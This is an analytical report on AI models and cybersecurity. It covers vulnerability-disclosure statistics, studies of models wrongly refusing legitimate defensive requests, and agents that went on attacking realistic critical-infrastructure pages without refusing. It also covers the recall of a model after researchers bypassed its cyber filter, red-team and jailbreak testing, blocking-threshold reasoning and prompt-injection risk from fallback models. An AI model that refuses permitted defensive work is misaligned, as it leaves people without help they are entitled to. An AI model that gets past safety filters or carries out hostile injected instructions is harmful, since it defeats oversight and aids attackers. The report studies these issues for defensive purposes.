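| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported findings that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number still unpatched tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched about 100 a month, and at that pace they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining findings already reported.

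Not all of those 4,458 are dangerous. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, so some describe flaws that don't exist, and maintainers will decide that others aren't worth fixing. Anthropic also misses some patches. On the other hand, it counts a flaw as patched once the project releases the fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it. The dashboard leaves out the flaws that partners found in their own products.

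Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, has tracked the project since April and reports far fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217, fewer than 1% of the 37,966 candidates, and calls the result a "staggering failure". The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger first lists each flaw only as a coded fingerprint, which avoids revealing the details early but lets outsiders confirm later what Anthropic had found.

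Anthropic reveals an entry's details only when the disclosure period ends, which probably explains why the ledger shows fewer fixes than the dashboard. Garrity's own research also found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, which suggests that 217 is too low. Most candidates have never reached a maintainer, so it is fairer to divide fixes by reports than by candidates. That rate is still low, at 629 patches out of 5,087 reports.

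### What happens to flaws that wait

Anthropic now holds details of thousands of flaws, and attackers could exploit those flaws if they obtained the details. The flaws existed before anyone scanned for them, so finding them didn't make the software weaker. But if a flaw goes unfixed for months, someone else has time to find it.

Garrity argues that this is already happening, because the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. But Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, so the rise is weaker evidence than it seems. Bugs that outsiders already knew about are marked "withdrawn" instead. Those entries rose from 245 to 419, but they also include findings that Anthropic retracted for other reasons.

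Anthropic nevertheless agrees with the concern. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that independent rediscovery of flaws is increasing as models improve. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic will therefore give maintainers 30 days before publication if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise, down from 90. It will negotiate longer periods where a fix can't be quick, such as in critical infrastructure.

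Anthropic hadn't kept to the old deadline either. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed 90 days without publication. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still overdue and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. Publication puts pressure on developers and warns users, but is risky before a patch exists. Anthropic plans to include a patch or other remedy with its reports where possible. That should help, though somebody still has to check that the fix works.

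The flaws may matter less in practice than the totals suggest. Garrity found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. Most of the others may have been of little use to attackers, or developers may have fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the programme. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and it is weak evidence about flaws that are still secret.

### How long the advantage lasted

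In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. OpenAI was already close. GPT-5.5 had come second to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym in May, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI also limited access to its cyber models, so the same skills didn't immediately become available to everyone.

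On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, judged the model's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners for two weeks before publishing the weights. This gave those partners a small head start.

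In the Anthropic post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". In one comparison, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Defenders thus had a little under five months between the launch of Glasswing and the release of a similar model that anyone could download.

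Open-source projects made little use of that time. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 ledger entries marked as fixed in early September, days after the GLM-5.3 weights came out. Even if the true number was two or three times higher, most of the reported flaws were still open. Large software makers probably gained more. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws within one browser version, and by May a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches.

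A shorter head start than Anthropic had expected might have been very harmful, but there is no sign of that so far. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that, by 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it is limited because victims usually can't tell which model an intruder used, and little more than a month had passed.

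### Defenders outside the programme

Critics of restricted release also point out that public models could already find many flaws. Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious ones in open-source code by February, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic accepts this, but argues that generally available models miss the most sophisticated flaws and are worse at exploitation. The ExploitGym results support the claim about exploitation. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore mainly kept back the ability to exploit flaws. Outside defenders could still search their code with a public model, but it was harder for them to prove which results were dangerous.

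After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 members, though Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic defends the small group by arguing that members' software runs in many other places, so one repair can protect millions of people who never use the model. This works well for a browser that updates itself, but it does much less for a company whose internal software has flaws that no member will ever look for.

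Z.ai, by contrast, argues for open weights. In a statement quoted in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it said that an open world "must also have an open shield". Anyone can use an open-weight model for defence without asking permission, but Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control what people do with the weights once they are public.

Anthropic's August service is a compromise between the two positions. A customer receives a list of the flaws that Mythos 5 finds, with suggested repairs, and a human has to approve every patch. The service still depends on customers scanning only code they own. It suits routine checks of a code base, but an investigator in the middle of a break-in has to ask questions that nobody planned for, and needs direct access to a model that will answer them.

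## How often models refuse defenders: a study of 2,390 competition requests

In March 2026, Campbell and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a study of how often models refuse to help defenders. They studied 2,390 requests from student blue teams at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the US. The students had permission to do the work they were asking about. Earlier tests, such as Meta's CyberSecEval 2, had measured false refusals on artificial requests.

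The students asked for help with tasks such as setting up firewalls, managing passwords, reading logs and taking malware apart. Each conversation has one question and one answer, so the data don't show whether a student tried again or found the answer elsewhere. Because all the students had permission, the study treats every refusal as a false positive.

The answers came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. All three date from 2024 and their developers have long since replaced them, so the refusal rates are out of date. The study is still useful for its attempt to explain why models refuse defenders.

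Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by pattern matching. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained even one typical phrase, such as a statement that the model can't help, an apology, a reference to policy or a warning about misuse. Similar programs sorted the requests by task and searched them for eleven security-sensitive terms, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and for signs that the student had permission.

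| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With a security-sensitive term | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
| With a stated authorization | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

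The overall rate is close to the average of the three models' rates, so each model probably received about a third of the requests. If students asked each model different questions, that could explain part of the gap between Claude and Llama.

### How reliable the labels are

Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50%. They conclude that the published rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow. The program flagged only 12.2% of the full dataset, so the sample must have heavily overrepresented flagged answers.

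The humans and the program agreed on 80% of the sample. Combined with the other two percentages, this means that about 35 of the 100 flagged answers weren't refusals, and about five of the 100 unflagged answers were. If the full dataset has the same error rates, the models refused about 189 of the 291 flagged requests and about 105 of the other 2,099. The total, 294, is close to the program's count of 291, so the overall rate may be about right, although this estimate depends heavily on the five missed refusals in the sample.

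The errors matter more when comparing tasks. One of the program's refusal phrases was "potentially malicious", so even a helpful answer explaining how to block potentially malicious traffic would match it. Such wording is common in advice about malware and about hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack), the two tasks with the highest refusal rates.

The refusal rate for hardening is also strange. Campbell and colleagues argue that models refuse defensive work because it resembles attack, but locking down a server resembles attack much less than looking for its vulnerabilities does. The group of hardening requests may also have been small, since seven refusals in 16 requests would give 43.8%. The study is better evidence that models refused some legitimate work than that they refused hardening most often.

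### Closeness in meaning or particular words

The models refused requests containing a security-sensitive term 2.72 times as often as requests without one. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but nobody had matched them. A student who mentioned an exploit was probably asking for something different from a student who wanted to open a firewall port, so the task could explain the refusals as well as the word could.

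The terms were also rare. The published rates imply that about 118 requests contained at least one of the eleven terms, and that the models refused 36 of those requests and 255 of the others. About seven in eight refused requests therefore contained none of the terms.

To find out what else the refused requests had in common, the researchers trained classifiers to predict refusals. One used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Another took only two inputs, whether the request contained a security-sensitive term and whether it contained a sign of authorization.

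The researchers compared the classifiers by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The classifier with embeddings reached 0.827 on requests it had not seen in training, and the one with terms and authorization reached 0.572.

Refused requests also tended to be similar in meaning to each other. Of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused one, the models had refused 3.3 on average, compared with 1.2 for an answered request. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models react to how similar a request is in meaning to harmful ones, rather than to single words. If so, a defender can't avoid refusals just by leaving out the word "exploit".

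Part of the gap between the two AUCs arises because about 90% of the requests contained neither a listed term nor a sign of authorization, so the second classifier could not tell them apart. It would have scored poorly even if the terms had a strong effect wherever they appeared. The list also left out obvious candidates such as "malware", "password" and "hack".

Embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning, so a fairer comparison would have been with a classifier that saw every word in the request. Students facing the same attack may also have sent nearly identical requests, which would have made prediction easier if they ended up in both the training and the test data. The results rule out the eleven terms as the main cause of refusals, but they don't separate the effect of meaning from that of vocabulary in general.

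The lead author's own summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), is less careful on this point and blames mainly "surface-level lexical cues". It adds that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already happening, but this effect disappeared if the request also contained attack terms or a claim of permission.

### Why stating permission might backfire

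The models refused requests with a stated authorization almost twice as often as requests without one. Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. A justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive. Or models may have learned to associate such statements with attempts to bypass safeguards, because attackers often pretend to be security researchers.

A typed claim of permission is weak evidence, but a model that ignored it would refuse equally often with or without it. Such a claim should raise suspicion only if attackers make it more often than defenders do.

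The students may also have mentioned permission mainly when their requests looked dangerous, in which case the task would explain both the mention of permission and the refusal. To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite the requests without the authorization, keeping the technical task the same. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or from roughly 29 to 18 refusals among about 130 requests.

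This is the study's best evidence that the statement itself caused refusals, but it is fairly weak because the rewriting also changed other words in at least one published example. Models' answers also vary from run to run, so some refused requests would have succeeded if resent unchanged. Running the original requests again would have shown how many.

Also, some of the roughly 130 requests probably did not claim permission. The program counted phrases such as "our network", which people use about their workplace without claiming special authority, and "defender", which is part of the name of Microsoft's antivirus software.

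The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests that contained both an attack term and a sign of authorization. The other figures imply that this group had about ten requests, of which the models refused five. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

### What fewer refusals would cost

The dataset has no requests from attackers, so it can't show how much harm the refusals prevented. A model that answered every request, including those from criminals, would have had the best possible refusal rate, 0%. Llama refused the fewest students, but that may be because it would help anyone.

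To train competitors, one student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and Llama refused. The request was legitimate, but a criminal would find the tool just as useful, and Llama couldn't check who was asking. It is right to count the refusal as a false positive when measuring what defenders lose, but that doesn't show the refusal was unreasonable given the information Llama had.

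Campbell and colleagues recommend that models learn from past false refusals and use longer conversations to work out a user's intent. Linder and colleagues object that users can hide malicious intent, and would judge only a request's technical content. Technical content is enough to judge most hardening requests. For example, Linder and colleagues rate a request to tighten permissions in a company's cloud settings as negligible risk, whoever sends it.

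Neither approach settles whether to grant the request for the password tool. The requested content is useful to an attacker, who could invent the same story over a long conversation as easily as in one sentence.

How much the refusals hurt the students is also unclear. Campbell and colleagues describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result. A refusal may have delayed a student by a few seconds or led to the loss of an important server.

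They do make a reasonable argument that refusals burden defenders more than attackers. An attacker can choose a model that doesn't refuse, while a defender at a company may have to use the model it has approved. But defenders sometimes have the same choice, as Hugging Face had in its investigation.

### Refusals by newer models

Later tests show whether newer models still make the same kinds of mistake, but their rates can't be compared with the 12.2% to find a trend because the tasks were different.

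*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, most from late 2025. Each model worked as an agent and made five attempts at each of 20 tasks that involved attacking a website. In one setting, the targets were simple practice servers that the researchers displayed under the addresses of real websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max refused every time. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time.

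These refusals blocked harmless work, but they were understandable because the addresses belonged to real organisations. Jones and colleagues think an agent should examine the target before it decides. The practice servers were so bare that a quick look would have shown they were for practice.

In another setting, the researchers placed realistic pages with vulnerabilities inside real government, healthcare, power and transport websites. They argue that an agent should always refuse to attack such targets. Six of the eight models refused 5% of the time or less, including the two Claude models, which never refused. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time and GPT-5.1 Codex Max 21%.

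The models had often recognised that they were on a real site. When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 about the first page it had fetched, it identified the site as real in 85% of cases. But agents examined the target and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

The instructions also differed between the two settings, so the realism of the pages may not be the main reason for the reversal. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 went from refusing all the harmless tasks to refusing none of the dangerous ones. Making it more or less cautious overall would have reduced one error and left the other as bad or worse. As in the competition study, the models relied on how a request looked.

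The most recent measurements come from Saebo and colleagues, whose benchmark includes 430 defensive requests to read source code and explain a vulnerability without demonstrating or exploiting it. Two leading models from the same year responded very differently. GPT-6 Astra refused five of the requests, while the published rates imply that Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 209, or 49%.

Some of Opus 5.5's refusals look like mistakes even by Anthropic's own standards, since the company lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. An agent might have triggered the filters by going beyond the task and trying to exploit what it found, but this seems unlikely to explain nearly half the cases.

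Other refusals are deliberate. The filters that Anthropic built for the earlier Claude Opus 5 block the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which are in machine code that people can't easily read. Anthropic says it blocks this because attackers do it more often than defenders. The filters also block a hospital that wants to check software it bought without the source code, and would continue to do so until Anthropic changed the policy or gave the hospital special access.

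Authorization does not have a consistent effect now, and may never have had one. When Saebo and colleagues added context to requests, Opus 5.5 answered between 27 and 37 of 73 safe requests, depending on the wording, compared with 39 without the addition. GPT-5.6 Terra instead became more permissive, refusing between 16 and 39 of 77 risky requests, compared with 42 without the addition. The researchers ran each version only once, so the smaller differences could be chance.

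The way models refuse has also changed. Campbell and colleagues looked for refusals in the text of the answers and attributed them to what the models had learned. Closed models' refusals now come almost entirely from separate filters. Those filters may also react to similarity in meaning, but we can't tell from the 2024 data. Open-weight models still refuse least.

Developers' figures can make refusals seem rarer than they are for defenders. Anthropic said that safeguards switched under 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions to another model (The Hacker News, 2026). This figure covers sessions of every kind and includes correct switches. If 2% of sessions involved security work, the safeguards could interrupt all of them and the total could still be under 5%.

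The refusal rate was much higher in outside tests that covered only sensitive subjects. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, although its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

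## Where to set the blocking threshold: the recall and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with cyber filters that it admitted were stricter than ideal. Users soon complained that the filters blocked harmless work. On 12 June the US government restricted the model because researchers had found a way to bypass the filters. Anthropic now faced objections that the filters were both too strict and too weak, and it had to decide where to set the blocking threshold before it could bring the model back.

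### Nineteen days offline

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which selected Glasswing partners could use with the cyber safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from both models wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

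Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Some websites wrongly date the return to 18 June.

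The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models. It advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Anthropic had no such check, so it shut off access for all users when the order restricted only some of them.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences, and that the order left them less time to prepare before attackers caught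 up. But these companies could still use other models, so they lost only the advantage Mythos 5 had over the next best tool.

### What the bypass exposed

The government has explained its decision only briefly. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. These statements don't show how dangerous officials thought the bypass was.

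Researchers at Amazon found the bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

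If these tests were fair, Amazon's bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result and didn't explain in its post how it prompted the weaker models. A model finds a flaw more easily if the prompt points it to the right part of the code. Still, Haiku 4.5's success suggests that at least the exploit demonstration was simple.

A better argument for the government's concern is that the answers in Amazon's report, even if harmless, showed a gap in the filter, and the model behind it had Mythos 5's skills. Someone who had found one gap might find a more dangerous one. In a brief test before launch, the UK's AISI had already made progress towards a universal bypass, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But Anthropic reported that outsiders in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass without finding one.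 It also reports that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

The concern was reasonable, but the order was a poor response to it. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign criminal. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users had no need for a way around Fable's filter because their cyber safeguards were already lifted. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop.

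### Benign, ambiguous and harmful requests

Anthropic's diagrams of the filter place requests on a line from benign (fixing a known bug) through ambiguous (searching for vulnerabilities) to harmful (building a chain of exploits). The filter blocks harmful and ambiguous requests and, as a safety margin, some that are probably benign. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

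Anthropic's July list of cyber uses divides requests more finely, into four groups. The filter should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing. It should allow benign work and many low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning public systems, although the safety margin still catches a large share of the low-risk group.

Searching for vulnerabilities appears in two of the four groups. Anthropic wanted to allow searches for flaws that other models could find and block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. This rule is hard to enforce, because the filter has to allow or block a search before anyone knows which flaws the code contains. It also keeps defenders from using Fable 5 to find the flaws that no other model can find.

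When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic estimated at launch that this would happen in under 5% of sessions. That estimate covers all of Fable 5's filters, including those for biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers).

The notice lets users know which model they are dealing with, but it also lets attackers test the filter. Anthropic at first kept some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible. The post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the company's apology for this and its warning that visible safeguards would temporarily cause more false positives. Because attackers could now see when they had been caught, Anthropic had to block a wider range of requests to stop them from finding a way past the filter.

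The safety margin is also meant to limit the harm from small failures. Someone who gets slightly past the filter can only get answers to requests in the margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor bypass. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal bypass unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's bypass as minor.

### Calculating the threshold

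The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the added harm from answering a harmful request, and *B* the loss from blocking a legitimate one. Answering costs *pH* on average, and blocking costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is therefore the better choice when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a block costs a legitimate user $10 of working time, while answering a criminal adds $10,000 of damage. The threshold is then 10 / 10,010, or about 0.1%. The developer should block even a request that is 99.8% likely to be innocent, because the 0.2% chance of answering a criminal adds $20 of expected damage, compared with an expected loss of about $10 from blocking. If the added damage were only $90, the threshold would be 10%.

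This is also why Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic expected many false positives but thought misuse could be catastrophic, and when *H* is large enough, even a tiny chance of misuse justifies a block.

*H* should include only the harm that the block would prevent. Suppose the criminal in the first example could do $9,900 of the $10,000 damage with another model. Blocking then prevents only $100, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 9.1%. A developer that counted the full $10,000 would block a request with a 1% chance of being harmful. That block would prevent $1 of expected damage and cost legitimate users an expected $9.90.

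By Anthropic's account, *H* was close to zero for the answers in Amazon's report because other models would give the same answers without a bypass. The blocking threshold for such requests is then close to 100%, so even a request that probably came from a criminal would hardly be worth blocking.

A developer using this reasoning also needs to consider what other developers do. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and each answers a dangerous request because the other two would. They could prevent a great deal by all blocking it, even though one company blocking it alone would prevent nothing. A shared standard or a law could solve this for closed models, but not for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Nobody can withdraw those, so attackers will keep access to at least the skill they provide.

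The minimum is rising, but the best closed models are also improving. The open-weight GLM-5.3 built 50 exploits in 410 attempts. Mythos 5.1 built 222 on what appears to be the same test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. *H* was therefore still large for exploit writing.

The fallback affects *B* in the same way. A blocked user gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so *B* is the difference between that answer and Fable's. This difference may be close to zero for a routine question, but it is much larger for a difficult task or for investigators responding to an ongoing break-in, as Fable's refusals at Hugging Face showed in July. Opus 4.8 also has filters, so some users may get no answer.

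The formula needs a safety margin only if the filter's estimate of *p* is inaccurate, and attackers disguise their requests to lower that estimate. If a criminal can make a request with a 5% chance of being harmful look like one with a 0.5% chance, a filter set at 1% will let it through, but one set at 0.2% will still catch it. Lowering the threshold provides the margin, but it also blocks more requests from honest users, who have no reason to disguise them.

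### Why most blocks fall on legitimate users

Criminals send only a small share of the requests a public model receives, so most of the requests that even a very accurate filter blocks will come from other people. If a model gets 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, a filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest will block 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones.

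| Requests | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 malicious | 990 | 10 |
| 999,000 legitimate | 49,950 | 949,050 |

Of the 50,940 blocks, 49,950 (98%) are wrong. The invented 5% is the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks, while Anthropic's launch estimate, also 5%, is for the share of sessions in which the filter blocks anything, rightly or wrongly.

A filter may be worth having even if 98% of its blocks are wrong. It makes about 50 wrong blocks for each right one, so its blocks are worthwhile overall if answering a malicious request does more than about 50 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. If the harm from blocking a legitimate request (*B*) is $10, the break-even harm from answering a malicious one (*H*) is about $505.

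However, this average is a bad guide to how wide the safety margin should be, because the original filter could be worthwhile even if widening the margin is not. Suppose Anthropic widened the margin and caught five of the remaining ten malicious requests, but blocked another 5% of the legitimate ones. That would be 9,990 more wrong blocks for each extra catch, so the change would be worthwhile only if *H* were above $99,900.

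Screening requests in stages can reduce wrong blocks. Fable 5.1's filter starts with a probe, a detector that uses little compute and monitors the model's internal activity to flag conversations related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines only the flagged conversations, and the filter uses both results to decide whether to block. In the example, suppose the probe passes on 20,000 requests, including all 1,000 malicious ones. If the second stage still catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the other 19,000, it makes 990 right blocks and 950 wrong ones.

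That is probably too optimistic, because the legitimate requests that reach the second stage are the ones that look most like attacks. If that stage blocks 30% of them, it makes 5,700 wrong blocks, about 85% of the total. Almost all of these affect people doing security work. The rate of wrong blocks can therefore be low across all users but high among defenders.

### The fix and its cost

Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic published no figure for this increase with the announcement. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, reports that within days some users complained of tighter restrictions on coding.

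For the reported technique alone, the fix was a bad trade by Anthropic's own account, because *H* was close to zero and the fix noticeably disrupted programmers' work. It may also have stopped more dangerous variants, but the 99% figure covers only the reported technique. The fix made more sense as a way to get the model back. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes the extra safeguards as part of Anthropic's agreement with the government, and a few more blocked debugging requests were less harmful to users than losing Fable 5 altogether.

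The agreement shows that the two kinds of error can affect a developer unequally. Thousands of false positives led to complaints, while one publicised false negative led to a shutdown. A developer in that position has reason to include its own risk of another recall in *H*, and so set the threshold lower than is best for its users and the public.

### A scale for bypasses

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. It began drafting a severity scale with four criteria, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

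| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow target | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | The technique is already public |

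In the July draft, assessors add up the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result, for example if a bypass reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. A bypass with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

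Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that nothing else could find the flaw at the time, so a bypass that let a model find it would have received a high score. Today the same bypass would get CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the same model output would add no harm.

Amazon's bypass would also get CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. That would settle the dispute in favour of Anthropic, which drafted the scale just after the recall. The rule is still sound, because a block that prevents no harm has no benefit. But the score depends on which other models the assessors try and how much they help those models. A developer has a strong incentive to find a weaker model that succeeds, so an independent tester should make this comparison.

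The scale corresponds to only part of the threshold formula. Capability gain is close to *H*, and the other three criteria help predict how often attackers would obtain that gain. Nothing in the scale corresponds to *B*. Two bypasses can both be CJS-2 even if the fix for one affects no legitimate users and the fix for the other blocks a tenth of ordinary debugging. The score can help a developer decide which bypass to examine first, but the developer also needs to estimate how a fix would affect legitimate users before changing the filter.

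Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to report significant bypasses promptly. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit bypasses of Fable 5. These steps make the next dispute more likely to start with shared evidence.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic next released Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the model's cyber filters switch to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5's do. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. It was better at attacks, so Anthropic widened the safety margin again, but still expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch.

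These two changes are compatible because Anthropic also changed what the filter was meant to block. Any user could ask Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, so those requests no longer counted as ambiguous. The filter also got better at recognising defensive work such as patching and incident response. A personal blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), reports Anthropic's figure of 60% fewer cyber false positives.

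Tests of Fable 5.1 found little sign that this had made the filter easier to get past. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker built by Anthropic. The testing company Trajectory Labs made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to get exploits for known flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by also using a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as well by themselves. But if Fable 5.1's contributions did help, a filter that judges one request at a time will underestimate *H*.

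The remaining false positives reduced Fable 5.1's measured performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the cyber filters intervened, although paddo points out that the tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and none involve security work. The size of the gap is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points. If those errors are independent, the 5.1-point gap is a little under twice its own standard error. Anthropic had also used an earlier, less precise version of the filters, so the effect on customers may have been smaller.

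Switching to Opus 4.8 can also create a security risk. Agents face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. In one of the tests that paddo describes, Opus 4.8 or another fallback model answered 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack came from those answers, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable gave directly. The comparison somewhat overstates Fable's advantage, because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most dangerous. But a defensive agent often has to read hostile material, which is when the filter is most likely to switch it to an older model.

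Switching to a fallback model can also produce an answer that the original model would have refused to give. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. For those requests, blocking doesn't prevent the harm that *H* is supposed to measure.

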